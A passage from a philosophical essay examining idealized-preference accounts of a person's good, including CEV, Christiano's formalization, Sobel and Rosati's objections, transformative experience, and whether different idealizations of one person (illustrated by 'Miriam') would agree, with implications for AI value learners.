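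They see an important difference, however. Ideal-advisor theorists usually try to say what it is for something to be good for a person, so their accounts have to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is only meant to help an AI find out what is good for the person, so it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

Muehlhauser and Williamson adapt Bostrom's parliamentary model to show how an AI might extrapolate one person's preferences. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times in their life and developing in different ways. It would appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote and trade, and take the outcome as its estimate of what the person values. Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that this avoids at least three of four objections that Sobel raised against ideal-advisor theories.

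They admit that someone must choose the parliament's members carefully. If most of the ways a person could develop would drive them mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament might be mad. Detailed simulations might also be conscious beings to whom we have moral obligations. One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept voting as the final answer to how we should compare different people's well-being.

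In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky explains that he wanted a precise definition of helping people, like the definition of a winning position in chess. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, but once a winning position is precisely defined, a program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, and a real program would have something to approximate. The basic method, as in the petrol example, is to keep what the person ultimately values, replace their beliefs with the AI's better ones, and see what they would then choose.

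Yudkowsky concedes that correcting the beliefs in an accurate model of human decisions would not be enough to turn it into consistent advice. Such a model would be messy, and it might not separate neatly into values and beliefs.

It also matters what the AI is estimating. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew what their own parliaments had decided. That is plausible if there is already a fact about what they value and the parliament's decision is evidence of it. But Arbital presents CEV alongside a theory of ethics on which asking what is right is the same as asking what one's idealized self would want. Anyone who combines that theory with personal CEV can blame a bad result on an inaccurate estimate only if the AI has carried out the idealization wrongly. They therefore have to defend the idealization in every case,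 as Railton does.

### Christiano's simulated deliberation

Yudkowsky never specified his dynamic precisely. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal exactly by leaving nearly all the thinking to a simulated person. His proposal has four steps:

1. Define a mathematical model $H$ of one person's brain.
2. Define an imaginary environment $E$ in which this person has time to think and access to very powerful resources.
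3. Let the person deliberate there until they settle on a utility function $U_{H,E}$, which gives each possible world a score.
4. Have the AI choose the action that maximizes the expected score.

In symbols, the AI chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{H,E}(w) \mid a\,\right]$$

where $w$ is the world that results from action $a$. The expectation covers the AI's uncertainty both about what will happen and about what the person would conclude.

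The AI can treat $U_{H,E}$ as a latent target and look for evidence about it without running the simulation. The definition fixes $U_{H,E}$ even if nobody can compute it, just as the definition of pi fixes digits that nobody has worked out. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the person would end up giving plan A a score of 10 and a 0.3 probability that they would give it 0. In either case, they would give plan B a score of 6. The AI would choose plan A, because its expected score is 7. If the AI then learned something that lowered the 0.7 to 0.5, plan A's expected score would fall to 5 and the AI would switch to plan B.

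Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. In a separate essay, *Indirect decision theory*, he considered scoring actions directly instead of worlds, but he was unsure whether this would be a satisfactory alternative, since maximizing expected utility over worlds may be a useful principle for organizing an AI system.

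Christiano's proposal is more precise than Yudkowsky's because it covers much less. He leaves the person to decide how knowledge should change their desires and which of their motives deserve weight. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that he has formalized a way of handing the extrapolation to simulated humans, not the extrapolation itself. It proposes instead that scientists identify the procedure by which humans decide, idealize that procedure by its own criteria, and give the result to an AI. This would explain more, but it requires a theory of human decision-making that nobody has.

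Delegation also has risks. The imaginary environment is unlike any that people have lived in, and someone who spent a very long time there might become obsessed or fall for an attractive but bad idea. If we would call such an outcome a mistake, we cannot also say that whatever the person concludes is correct by definition. And because Christiano's procedure uses one person's judgment, other people's interests count only as much as that person decides. Carlsmith argues more generally in *On the limits of idealized values* that hypothetical selves cannot tell us what to value unless we choose to let them.

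### Reflective endorsement in Anthropic's constitution

Companies that train language models have not adopted anything like CEV or Christiano's procedure as a training objective, but a related idea appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). This document sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its language model, Claude, to have, and by its own account it plays a crucial role in training. Carlsmith also wrote the essay on idealized values.

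According to the constitution, whether it is acceptable for someone to rely on Claude depends partly on whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. A shopkeeper who needs a small program may be glad never to learn how to write one, but a student on a programming course may want the same program this evening and still wish, on reflection, that Claude had made them work for it. Askell and colleagues also allow that reflection may refine the ethical ideals they describe.

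These clauses give Claude something to consider when it answers the student, but unlike Christiano's $U_{H,E}$, they do not define a quantity for a learning system to estimate. They do not specify how long the student should reflect, what the student should know, or what to do if two ways of reflecting would lead to different answers. The clauses can still affect what the model learns, because Anthropic uses the constitution in training. But a model trained to respect them learns to act as the text recommends, and it may still misjudge what the student would want on reflection.

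Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, note that Claude's constitution is written primarily for Claude, and that Anthropic hopes to instil values by explaining the reasons for them. This helps explain why the text can leave "on reflection" undefined. A human adviser also doesn't need a theory of ideal reflection to ask whether a client would later regret a decision.

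Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, think the constitution leaves too many ethical terms undefined, and recommend anchoring them in human rights law. That would give Claude a firmer standard for serious harms, but it would be less useful for the student, since human rights law has little bearing on whether someone should do their own programming exercises.

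## Whether one mind could compare all the lives a person might lead

A person's good on the whole depends on how the lives open to them compare, so full-information accounts have to say whether someone would be glad, knowing everything, to have led one kind of life instead of another. This is much harder to judge than whether a student will one day be glad that she did her own programming exercises, which is fairly easy to guess.

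Suppose Miriam is choosing between an enclosed religious order, where she would spend most of each day in silence and prayer, and a career in politics. On a full-information account, the better life for her is the one her idealized self would want her to lead, so that self must know what both lives would be like and be able to prefer one. Sobel's 2009 reply to Enoch traces such accounts back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that we find out which of two things is better for people by asking those fully acquainted with both. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this approach is unworkable because there may be nobody who is fully acquainted with two whole lives and can judge between them. He has not rejected idealization altogether, and his 2009 reply defends giving people a more accurate idea of their options.

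### Learning by report and learning by experience

Miriam's idealized self could read the diaries of nuns, find out how many novices leave the convent and why, and know every physical fact about what long silence does to a brain. Sobel thinks this is not enough, because some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, makes a similar point about choosing between two films. You may have plenty of accurate information about both and understand all of it, but you also need to know how each would affect you, and Shemmer thinks only someone who has seen the films could know this.

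In *Against Utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and collects replies to it. In one reply, Anton Tupa argues that an advisor could adequately assess a life from facts stated in words, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Tupa doubts that knowing how an experience feels involves any significant judgment of its value.

Tupa may be right about much that matters to Miriam. Miriam's idealized self could learn from reports whether the nuns run a good school, or how many of a politician's plans come to nothing. She could even learn that Miriam would love the convent after ten years there. But she might also learn that Miriam would love politics after ten years in it. Each life would have shaped the woman who loved it, and without a common scale, the reports do not help the idealized self decide which love counts for more.

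### Living each life and forgetting it

Perhaps the idealized self should live both lives, one after the other. Suppose she spends fifty years in the convent and then fifty in politics. She enters politics with memories of the convent, so she does not find out what politics would be like for Miriam, who has no such memories. The crowd at her first rally might seem trivial to her, or a great relief. If she began with politics, she would have the same trouble with the convent. (The order might also change what she ends up wanting, which is a separate problem for these accounts.)

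People who test ice cream have a small version of this difficulty and deal with it by cleansing their palates between flavours. The equivalent for lives is amnesia. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Sobel considers this the most plausible way for an idealized self to gain the experience she needs. The procedure has four steps:

1. She lives one of the possible lives from the inside, with no memory of any other.
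2. When that life is over, she forgets it.
3. She does the same for every other life that matters to the comparison.
4. She recovers all her memories and compares the lives.

Sobel objects to the last step because suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. In her life as a nun, Miriam's idealized self was certain that God heard her prayers. When her memories return, she also remembers lives in which she thought prayer was a waste of time. She knows that she was once certain, but she may no longer recall what that was like, and the certainty may have been much of what made the life good.

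Ordinary memory has the same weakness. A woman who was devout at twenty and lost her faith at forty may remember her early life badly, but she probably still knows more about it than someone who never believed. So this objection shows that the advisor's judgment could be mistaken, but not that it would be worthless. The possibility of a mistake is still a serious problem for an account on which the advisor's judgment determines what is good for Miriam, because its defenders must explain what the judgment is mistaken about.

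Sobel also suggests that the whole process might drive the advisor insane. One could stipulate that she stays sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson answer that anyone similar enough to the actual person to set a standard for her might go mad, in which case the stipulation leaves no suitable advisor. Gwern calls the worry about insanity an obvious anthropomorphism, since a powerful enough mind need not have human weaknesses, and one reader of Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay makes the same complaint.

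This is a fair reply if the advisor is a computer that predicts what would suit Miriam. But a full-information account identifies her good with what *she* would want. Sobel, in a passage Murphy quotes, says the limitations that idealization removes have "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For instance, Miriam may value a close friendship partly because she has time for only a few. It is hard to say how an advisor who remembered the friends of ten thousand lives would feel about any of them.

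### The character it takes to appreciate a life

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that the advisor needs the right character as well as experience and a good memory. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) explains this by comparing lives with ice cream. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone deciding whether to spend her life attending kindly to other people or ignoring their feelings is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life.

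Miriam would need patience, humility and probably faith to appreciate the convent. To appreciate politics, she would need to enjoy a contest and not mind being disliked. If her advisor has only one of these characters, the advisor will understand only one of the lives from within. If the advisor takes on whatever character each life requires, she becomes, in Norlin's summary of Rosati, so "chameleon-like" that she has no independent personality with which to prefer one life to the other.

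Religious belief makes the difficulty greater. A fully informed advisor presumably knows whether God exists. If God does not exist, she cannot share the nuns' faith, so she cannot experience prayer as they do. If God exists, she cannot share the outlook of a politician who is comfortably sure that God does not exist. Amnesia would let her hold each belief in turn, but she has to compare the lives after her knowledge returns.

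Shemmer thinks Sobel and Rosati have shown that the idea of being fully informed is incoherent, because the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. He thinks their argument succeeds against the usual statements of full-information accounts, but that one interpretation of Railton can avoid it. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible.

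Norlin's caution seems justified. People often compare things they cannot experience together, such as a meal last night and one the week before. One reply that Gwern collects, from a thesis by Beaulieu, is that a good enough memory would let an advisor appreciate very different viewpoints. But memory works well for comparing meals partly because the diner's tastes stay much the same. Even with a perfect memory of both lives, Miriam's advisor would need some settled concerns of her own to choose between them.

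Those concerns could be the ones Miriam has now. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky says that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, and that he would not want this to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather have an advisor model how his present values judge possible futures, including how much he now values satisfying desires he may later acquire. Such an advisor has a standpoint and has nothing to forget. But Yudkowsky admits that this mostly moves Sobel's difficulty elsewhere, since someone must still work out how the advisor could care about a person's future selves without adopting their desires at full strength. Miriam's present values may also be a poor guide to contemplative prayer, which she has hardly tried.

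### Paul on transformative experience

Miriam herself faces a similar problem, even if she never thinks about idealized selves. In L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire*, a chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), you have a chance to become a vampire. You want to make the choice that will make your life go best. But you cannot know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, so you cannot compare that life with your present one.

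The convent may be like this for Miriam. According to the standard theory of rational choice, she should choose the option with the highest expected value, so she needs a value for each possible outcome. Paul argues that if she cannot know what living as a nun would be like, she cannot assign it a value. In Paul's view, she could still rationally choose the convent for the sake of revelation, that is, to discover what the life is like, whether or not she would enjoy it.

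Some philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, reply that the standard theory already allows for ignorance of this kind. If Miriam does not know how good the convent would be for her, she can spread her confidence over several possibilities. Say she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its value to her would be 10 and a 0.7 probability that it would be 2. The expected value is

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.4$$

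If she values a political career at 5, she should go into politics. If a month as a guest at the convent raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected value of becoming a nun would rise to 6, and she should do that instead.

Miriam also has evidence for the probabilities. Elizabeth Harman has argued that we can learn enough about transformative experiences from other people's testimony, and Miriam can talk to nuns, including some who left. Zimmerman (2020) argues that people can make informed decisions about unfamiliar things by inductive inference from their past experience, current preferences and understanding of how the world is organized. The paper models this inference with a form of Bayesian statistics that allows for uncertainty about how experiences are organized. Miriam has never lived in a convent, but she can draw on her experience of going on silent walks, singing in choirs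 and sharing a house with people she did not choose.

These replies seem right about Miriam's decision, and they suit a value learner, which always has to work with uncertain estimates. But they don't solve the problem for the full-information account. The 10 and the 2 are supposed to be possible values of convent life for Miriam, and on that account its value depends on what her idealized self would want. If no idealized self could compare the two lives, there is no value for the numbers to estimate.

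The replies also barely cover how the convent might change her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry treats whether we can know what an experience is like separately from whether a person can become someone new. Testimony can help Miriam learn what convent life is like, but however good it is, she still has to decide whether the 10 should reflect what she cares about now or what she would care about after twenty years as a nun.

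### Asking less of the advisor

Defenders of idealization can respond by giving up the advisor who has lived every life. Many questions about a person's good do not require one. Suppose Miriam has also injured her knee and must choose between surgery and six months of exercises. She has been in pain before, other patients can tell her most of what she does not know, and neither treatment is likely to change what she cares about. Sobel's and Rosati's objections hardly apply here, though they would apply to some treatments, such as one that gave hearing to a person deaf from birth. It is harder to find an advisor who has not lived every life but can still judge between the convent and politics.

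An advisor could compare lives two at a time, which would at least spare her from holding thousands of them in mind. Gwern describes a proposal of this kind that uses points to settle ties and inconsistencies. Suppose a life earns two points for each comparison it wins and one for each tie. The advisor is sure that life X is better than life Z, but she cannot tell whether life Y is better or worse than either of them. If the comparisons she cannot decide count as ties, X has three points, Y has two and Z has one, so the procedure ranks X above Y.

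This is sensible if there is already a fact about which life is better, because X's clear win over Z is some evidence that X is also better than Y. It makes less sense if the procedure is supposed to determine which life is better. Without Z, lives X and Y would tie, so a political career could stop being better for Miriam than the convent merely because a third option had disappeared. Comparing lives in pairs also doesn't help when the advisor cannot judge a particular pair. If the advisor rated only how pleasant each life feels from moment to moment, her character might not matter, but the account would become a form of hedonism.

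Another way to weaken the advisor is to give her less information. Murphy suggests, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that an account that requires less information might avoid Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin similarly suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept such an account, because what she calls "ordinary optimal conditions" are those of someone who is not upset and who knows the information that is available.

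How much this helps depends on where the limit falls. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, mostly agrees with Sobel but objects that restricting information to the science of the person's own day would make their good implausibly relative. A patient in 1800 might have agreed to be bled after learning everything then available, but bleeding would still have been bad for him. Norlin's version handles this case better, because the patient could have understood the facts about bleeding even though nobody could yet tell him.

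A defender could instead require only the information that would change the advisor's verdict. For Miriam's decision about her knee, this might be a few pages about recovery times and risks. She could ignore nearly everything else, including what it is like to be a nun. But knowing what it is like to be a nun might change the verdict when the choice is between the convent and politics, so the original difficulty remains for that choice.

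Muehlhauser and Williamson prefer a parliament of several advisors who vote and trade with one another. They designed it partly to meet another of Sobel's objections, "too many voices". Miriam's outlook will change as she grows older, so her idealized self at twenty-four may give different advice from her idealized self at sixty. Favouring one age would be arbitrary, and it would be optimistic to assume that they all agree. Combining their advice requires a procedure for trading off one self's advice against another's, which the parliament supplies. Yudkowsky comments that the number of voices is a problem only if it exceeds what the available hardware can model.

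Each member of a parliament lives only one life, so this model avoids the amnesia model's problems. But Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that, if Sobel is right about the need for experience, no member will be able to compare her own life with all the others. The member who became a nun may overvalue silence because she has never known the pleasure of winning an argument in public. One reader of the essay adds that each member might argue for whichever life would make the actual person most like herself. If so, the result for Miriam would depend on how many members were nuns and how many were politicians.

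Muehlhauser and Williamson allow that this could defeat a definition of a person's good, though perhaps not an AI's estimate of it. Gwern similarly thinks Sobel's argument depends on requiring a judge who never errs. Without that requirement, an advisor may have incomplete information or even sometimes contradict herself. Gwern adds that the requirement is too strong for any moral theory, since a utilitarian can also face questions that no computation could settle. That seems right about decision methods, but Sobel was criticizing a definition.

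The remaining option is to accept that some lives can't be ranked against each other. One reader of Gwern's essay compares a person's good with baldness, since a good definition of "bald" should not draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair. If Miriam's well-informed selves would divide over the convent, the reader would conclude that the convent and politics are incomparable for her. This is different from being equally good, because if they were equal, a slightly warmer convent would be better for her than politics. Incomparable lives may remain incomparable even after such an improvement.

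Accepting gaps is reasonable if there are not too many of them. Another reader has no trouble judging that a day spent with a good book is better than a day on which angry baboons attack you. Gwern replies that seeing that one simple computer program will stop does not solve Turing's halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will stop. Easy comparisons do show that an account with gaps could still answer many questions, such as the one about Miriam's knee. But if Sobel and Rosati are right, gaps will be common wherever living a life changes how a person judges it, not just between lives that are nearly equally good. An account with gaps may therefore give no answer to the largest choices people make.

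Railton hopes that a theory of desire might one day replace the idealized self, which suggests a further reply. The reader who defends gaps thinks such a theory might explain why information changes people's desires, for example because it shows them where they would find fun, intimacy, knowledge or autonomy. Miriam could learn from such a theory that the convent would give her a few very close friendships and little say over her day. She would still have to decide how to weigh intimacy against autonomy, and she might answer differently after ten years in either life.

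## Whether different idealizations give the same answer

Suppose some version of Miriam could compare the convent with politics after all, and preferred the convent. This would show that the convent is better for Miriam only if other equally well-informed and careful versions of her agreed. The indeterminacy objection is that they might disagree, because many idealization procedures are equally admissible. Where the resulting selves disagreed, there would be no fact about what is good for her.

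Sobel and Rosati doubted that any single advisor could judge between two very different lives. The indeterminacy objection applies even if every advisor can, because the advisors may disagree. More data would not settle the disagreement, since a learner that could predict exactly what each version of Miriam would say would still have several answers.

Nobody has carried out a full idealization, so nobody knows how much the results would differ. But the definitions leave open several things that could affect the results.

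### How the facts are presented

Brandt's patient has to picture the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, but Velleman objected that there is more than one way to represent the same facts. Miriam could read that the nuns keep silent for twenty hours a day, watch a film of a nun sitting alone at a window, or watch another film of the same nun smiling over her work in the same silence. All three are accurate, and the two films may be equally vivid, so Brandt's instructions do not specify which she should use.

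Small differences in wording affect what real people want. In *Goodness*, Geurts describes a 1987 experiment in which Levin asked people to imagine buying ground beef. One group read that it was "75% lean" and the other that it was "25% fat". These mean the same thing, but the first group rated the beef higher for quality and taste. Levin and Gaeth later found that the difference was smaller but still present after people had tasted the beef.

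A defender of idealization could fairly reply that a fully informed shopper would know both descriptions of the beef and see that they are equivalent. This reply is less convincing about the convent, because there are any number of accurate ways to describe it. If there is no complete list of these descriptions, Miriam cannot consider them all for equal lengths of time, and someone would have to decide how long she spends on each.

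Loeb argues that because full-information theories take a causal approach, focusing on what a person would come to want after receiving information, they fail to explain why informed desires are better. For example, labeling beef "75% lean" can make someone want it, even though the label gives the same information as "25% fat".

### The order of experiences

Even with one agreed way of presenting each experience, the order could matter. Suppose Miriam visits the convent twice. On one visit she sings with the choir, and on the other she scrubs pots in silence. Let $w$ be the strength of her desire to live there, and suppose each visit moves this desire halfway towards the value $v$ of that visit:

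$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \tfrac{1}{2}(v - w)$$

Her desire $w$ starts at 0. Singing has a value of 1 and scrubbing pots a value of 0. If she sings first, $w$ rises to 0.5, and scrubbing pots then lowers it to 0.25. If she scrubs pots first, $w$ stays at 0, and singing then raises it to 0.5. Suppose she wants to enter the convent whenever $w$ is above 0.4. She will want to enter if she sang last but not if she scrubbed pots last, even though she has had the same two experiences either way.

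Even if she alternated between singing and scrubbing for years, her desire would settle at about 0.67 after singing and 0.33 after scrubbing, still on either side of 0.4. These results assume that the latest experience always moves her halfway. If her desire were instead the average value of all her experiences, it would be 0.5 after both visits in either order. The example therefore shows only that order can matter. How much it matters for real people depends on how their desires respond to experience.

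In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith suspects that chance events in ordinary life have a good deal of influence on what people come to value. In one of his examples, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and begin spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you might have come to value other things. Carlsmith thinks that idealized reflection could also depend on similar accidents.

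If we ignore the process and ask directly what a fully informed Miriam would want, there may be no answer. Carlsmith doubts that such questions always have one, and compares them to asking whether he would be rotten if he were an egg. Eggs can be rotten or fresh, and it is hard to see what about him would decide which he would be.

### How much to change, and by what rules

Philosophers also disagree about how much the idealization should change. Murphy points out that Sidgwick and Railton give the idealized self perfect or full information, while Brandt gives it only established facts. Murphy thinks these differences should not distract us from what the accounts have in common, but they could change the answer for Miriam. Suppose that God does not exist and no human could ever establish this. If full information means everything there is to know, Miriam's idealized self has lost her faith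 and may see little point in the convent. If it means everything Miriam is capable of knowing, as Norlin suggests it might, her idealized self may still believe.

It is also unclear how long the idealized self should think. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for you as what you would want if ten copies of you thought about it for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. But the definition could instead specify a hundred copies or a billion years, and he compares this to a game in which players try to name the largest number. The exact stopping point would not matter if the answer eventually stopped changing, but any stopping point would be arbitrary if it kept changing.

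The rules of reasoning can also affect the answer. Carlsmith describes Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap one ticket for another, so she could go round this circle losing money. He supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third, which means giving up her preference for Los Angeles over New York. But she could also break the circle by giving up either of her other two preferences, which would put San Francisco or Los Angeles first.

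Francene may already know the three cities well, so learning more about them might not help her. She could give up her weakest preference, but she could equally well keep the preferences she has held longest. Carlsmith raises the same problem for reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone using it has to decide how much weight to give simple principles. In science, simplicity may be a good guide because the truth is often simple. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, no truth about value exists before the idealization, so we cannot justify favouring simple principles by saying they are more likely to be true.

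### Carlsmith's many selves

Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value had been that it depends on what an idealized self would value, but he doubts that this view can provide a single authoritative standard.

He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" on a particular line of its code. They could make Clippy cleverer and better informed and check that this line had not changed. People have no such line; their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are mixed together, and an idealization has to turn this mixture into something that plays the role of Clippy's code. We therefore cannot reject a procedure on the grounds that it changes a person's true values, because on this view those values are whatever the right procedure produces, and we have not yet said which procedure is right.

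One worry is that a fully informed self might be very strange. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something Carlsmith cannot understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe thinks that would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious or may simply have become an alien, and Carlsmith asks whether there is any answer as to which.

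His less exotic cases raise the same question. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Should your idealized self read it? Before reading it, you might regard the book as brainwashing, but afterwards as a revelation. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss may come to think that using it is the highest good, which could be an insight or an addiction. These cases are harder than the petrol case because nobody in them is mistaken about the facts.

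Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right procedure. Full information alone leaves conflicts like Francene's unresolved. We could use the procedure the actual person favours, but people may favour several procedures, or one that fixes their present beliefs before they have learned much. We could use the procedure the idealized person would favour, but we would first need to know how to idealize them. The resulting self's approval of the procedure that created it isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

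Carlsmith allows that the procedures might mostly converge, but he thinks we should stop expecting them to give us a final answer. He imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and see how different choices would turn out. The ghost is not much cleverer than he is, and if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then lets the ghost copy and modify itself, and build a civilization of ghosts. As the ghosts become harder to understand, he trusts them less. Eventually, deciding whether they have gone wrong seems to him more like creating a standard than discovering one.

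Carlsmith treats idealized selves as possible advisers, and the actual person has to choose which of them to follow and how far. The person would still have to choose how far to follow even if every idealization procedure produced the same self. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self and the parts of him that would create it.

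On this view, people can still make mistakes about means, so the man with the petrol is still wrong. But if the remaining choices create a standard, it is hard to see how Miriam could get them wrong, and she may be worried about getting them wrong. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such choices could avoid being arbitrary. His argument gives good reason to doubt that the idealized self has already settled every question about a person's values, but less reason to think that the person's choice can settle the rest.

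### When the selves rank lives differently

Idealized selves who disagree on some questions may still agree on others. Suppose Miriam could also take over her family's farm. Like Francene, she has preferences that go in a circle: she prefers a life of silence in the convent (S) to politics (P), politics to farming (F), and farming to the convent. Three admissible idealizations each break the circle in a different place, but all three rank a life of severe illness last.

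| Preference given up | Resulting ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Farming over the convent | S, P, F, illness |
| The convent over politics | P, F, S, illness |
| Politics over farming | F, S, P, illness |

If the three selves vote, S beats P, P beats F, and F beats S, each by two votes to one. The vote brings back the circle that each self had removed. A learner could compare two of the lives and then compare the winner with the third, but the third would always win, so someone who wanted Miriam to go into politics could get that result by introducing politics last.

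The learner could instead accept a ranking only when all the idealized selves agree. If $A$ is the set of admissible idealizations, this rule is

$$x \succ y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x \succ_i y \text{ for every } i \in A$$

where $x \succ_i y$ means that the self produced by idealization $i$ prefers life $x$ to life $y$. The rule places illness below S, P and F and leaves those three unranked. So it would be a mistake for Miriam to choose an illness over the farm, even though there is no fact about whether the farm is best for her.

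Economists have a similar rule for actual choices. In a 2009 paper, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare when their choices vary with conditions that seem irrelevant to it, such as the wording of a label. Under their rule, one option is unambiguously better than another for a person if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a shopper chooses beef over chicken when the beef is labeled "75% lean", but chicken over beef when the beef is labeled "25% fat". The rule does not rank beef against chicken. But if the shopper never buys spoiled fish when beef is available, however the beef is labeled, the rule ranks beef above spoiled fish.

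Unlike a majority vote, this rule cannot produce a circle. If it ranked S above P, P above F and F above S, Miriam could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because she never chooses a life when a higher-ranked one is available. But the rule is very permissive, because no choice counted as evidence can be a mistake. Choosing something from a menu shows that nothing else on it is unambiguously better. An addict who chooses the drug late at night therefore makes no mistake by this standard, even if he refuses it every morning.

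Bernheim and Rangel let economists exclude choices made under a misunderstanding, such as reaching for a glass of petrol. Their rule is much easier to apply to data because nobody has to work out what an idealized self would want. But whoever applies it has to decide which choices to exclude, much as a philosopher has to decide which idealizations to admit. Each extra condition or idealization can remove rankings but never add one. If someone admitted a procedure that led Miriam to prefer illness, even the ranking of illness below the farm would disappear.

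### What each reply costs a learner

The most reasonable reply seems to be to accept partial determinacy, as the unanimity rule does. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, whatever else they disagree about. Agreement of this kind covers a lot of what people need from advice. A learner that helps Miriam avoid illness, debt and fraud may never reach a question that her idealized selves disagree on.

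When a learner reaches a choice on which a person's idealized selves disagree, it needs another rule. Suppose Miriam has a place at a convent near her sister, which all her idealized selves prefer to an otherwise identical convent far away, but they disagree about whether either convent is better than politics. A learner that makes any change the selves don't unanimously oppose could swap the nearby convent for politics, and then politics for the distant convent, leaving Miriam worse off by every self's standard. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything that all the selves rank below one of those options. But this rule doesn't determine whether the learner should recommend politics to begin with.

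The learner might treat the disagreement as ordinary uncertainty. Robert Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes uncertainty from indeterminacy using a promise to vote for someone called Mary. If you have forgotten whether you made the promise, you are uncertain. If you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were drunk enough to make it a borderline case of promising, there is nothing further to find out. Some theories treat such borderline cases like ordinary uncertainty and others do not, and Williams thinks it too early to say which approach will succeed. He is concerned with what people morally ought to do, but a learner advising Miriam must also choose whether to treat indeterminacy like uncertainty.

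Whether one of Miriam's idealized selves is the right one matters because an uncertain learner looks for information. Suppose each of her three idealized selves gives 10 points to its favourite of S, P and F, 5 to the next and 0 to the last. A learner that assigns each self a one-in-three chance of being the only right one calculates an expected score of 5 points for each life. If it could find out which self was right, it could choose that self's favourite and get 10. It would therefore value this information at up to 5 points, and might keep questioning Miriam or delay her decision to get it. If there is no right self to find, this wastes her time.

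Averaging the selves' scores gives the same three-way tie, at 5 points each, but the tie disappears if we change the scale. Doubling the scores of the self that prefers politics raises the average for politics to about 8.3, with 6.7 for the farm and 5 for the convent. To justify either scale, the learner would need a way to compare how strongly different idealized selves want things. The average also depends on how we count procedures. If we split the procedure that favours the convent into two nearly identical ones, the convent wins with 6.25 points, so an engineer could change the advice just by adding another version of a simulation.

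Using only one procedure avoids these problems by giving the learner a single ranking to act on, but the learner's advice then depends on whoever chose the procedure. Unless they have a good reason for the choice, Miriam is following their preference for one version of her over another, and a good reason may itself require a view about what is good for people. If the learner reports a single confident answer, it might also hide this dependence from her. It could instead tell her which other procedures would have changed the result.

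Letting Miriam choose respects her more than the other replies do, and it fits Carlsmith's view that the choice is hers. Some might still argue that she should follow an idealization, since she will gain if the procedures converge and lose nothing if they don't. One reader of Carlsmith's essay replies that this is true only of people whose values are still unsettled. If Miriam is already devoted to the convent, she risks losing something she cares about by deferring to a procedure that might lead her to abandon it.

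But a learner cannot always ask. If Miriam is unconscious after an accident, the learner may have to act before she can choose anything. And when it can ask, it may influence her answer. In the example of the two visits, an assistant that arranged for her to scrub pots last would leave her with a desire of 0.25, and she would turn the convent down. If it arranged for her to sing last, she would enter. Leaving the decision to her would not by itself avoid this problem, but the assistant could tell her about the effect and let her choose the order, or wait a few weeks and ask her again.

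## Whether the idealization can be specified without assuming what is good

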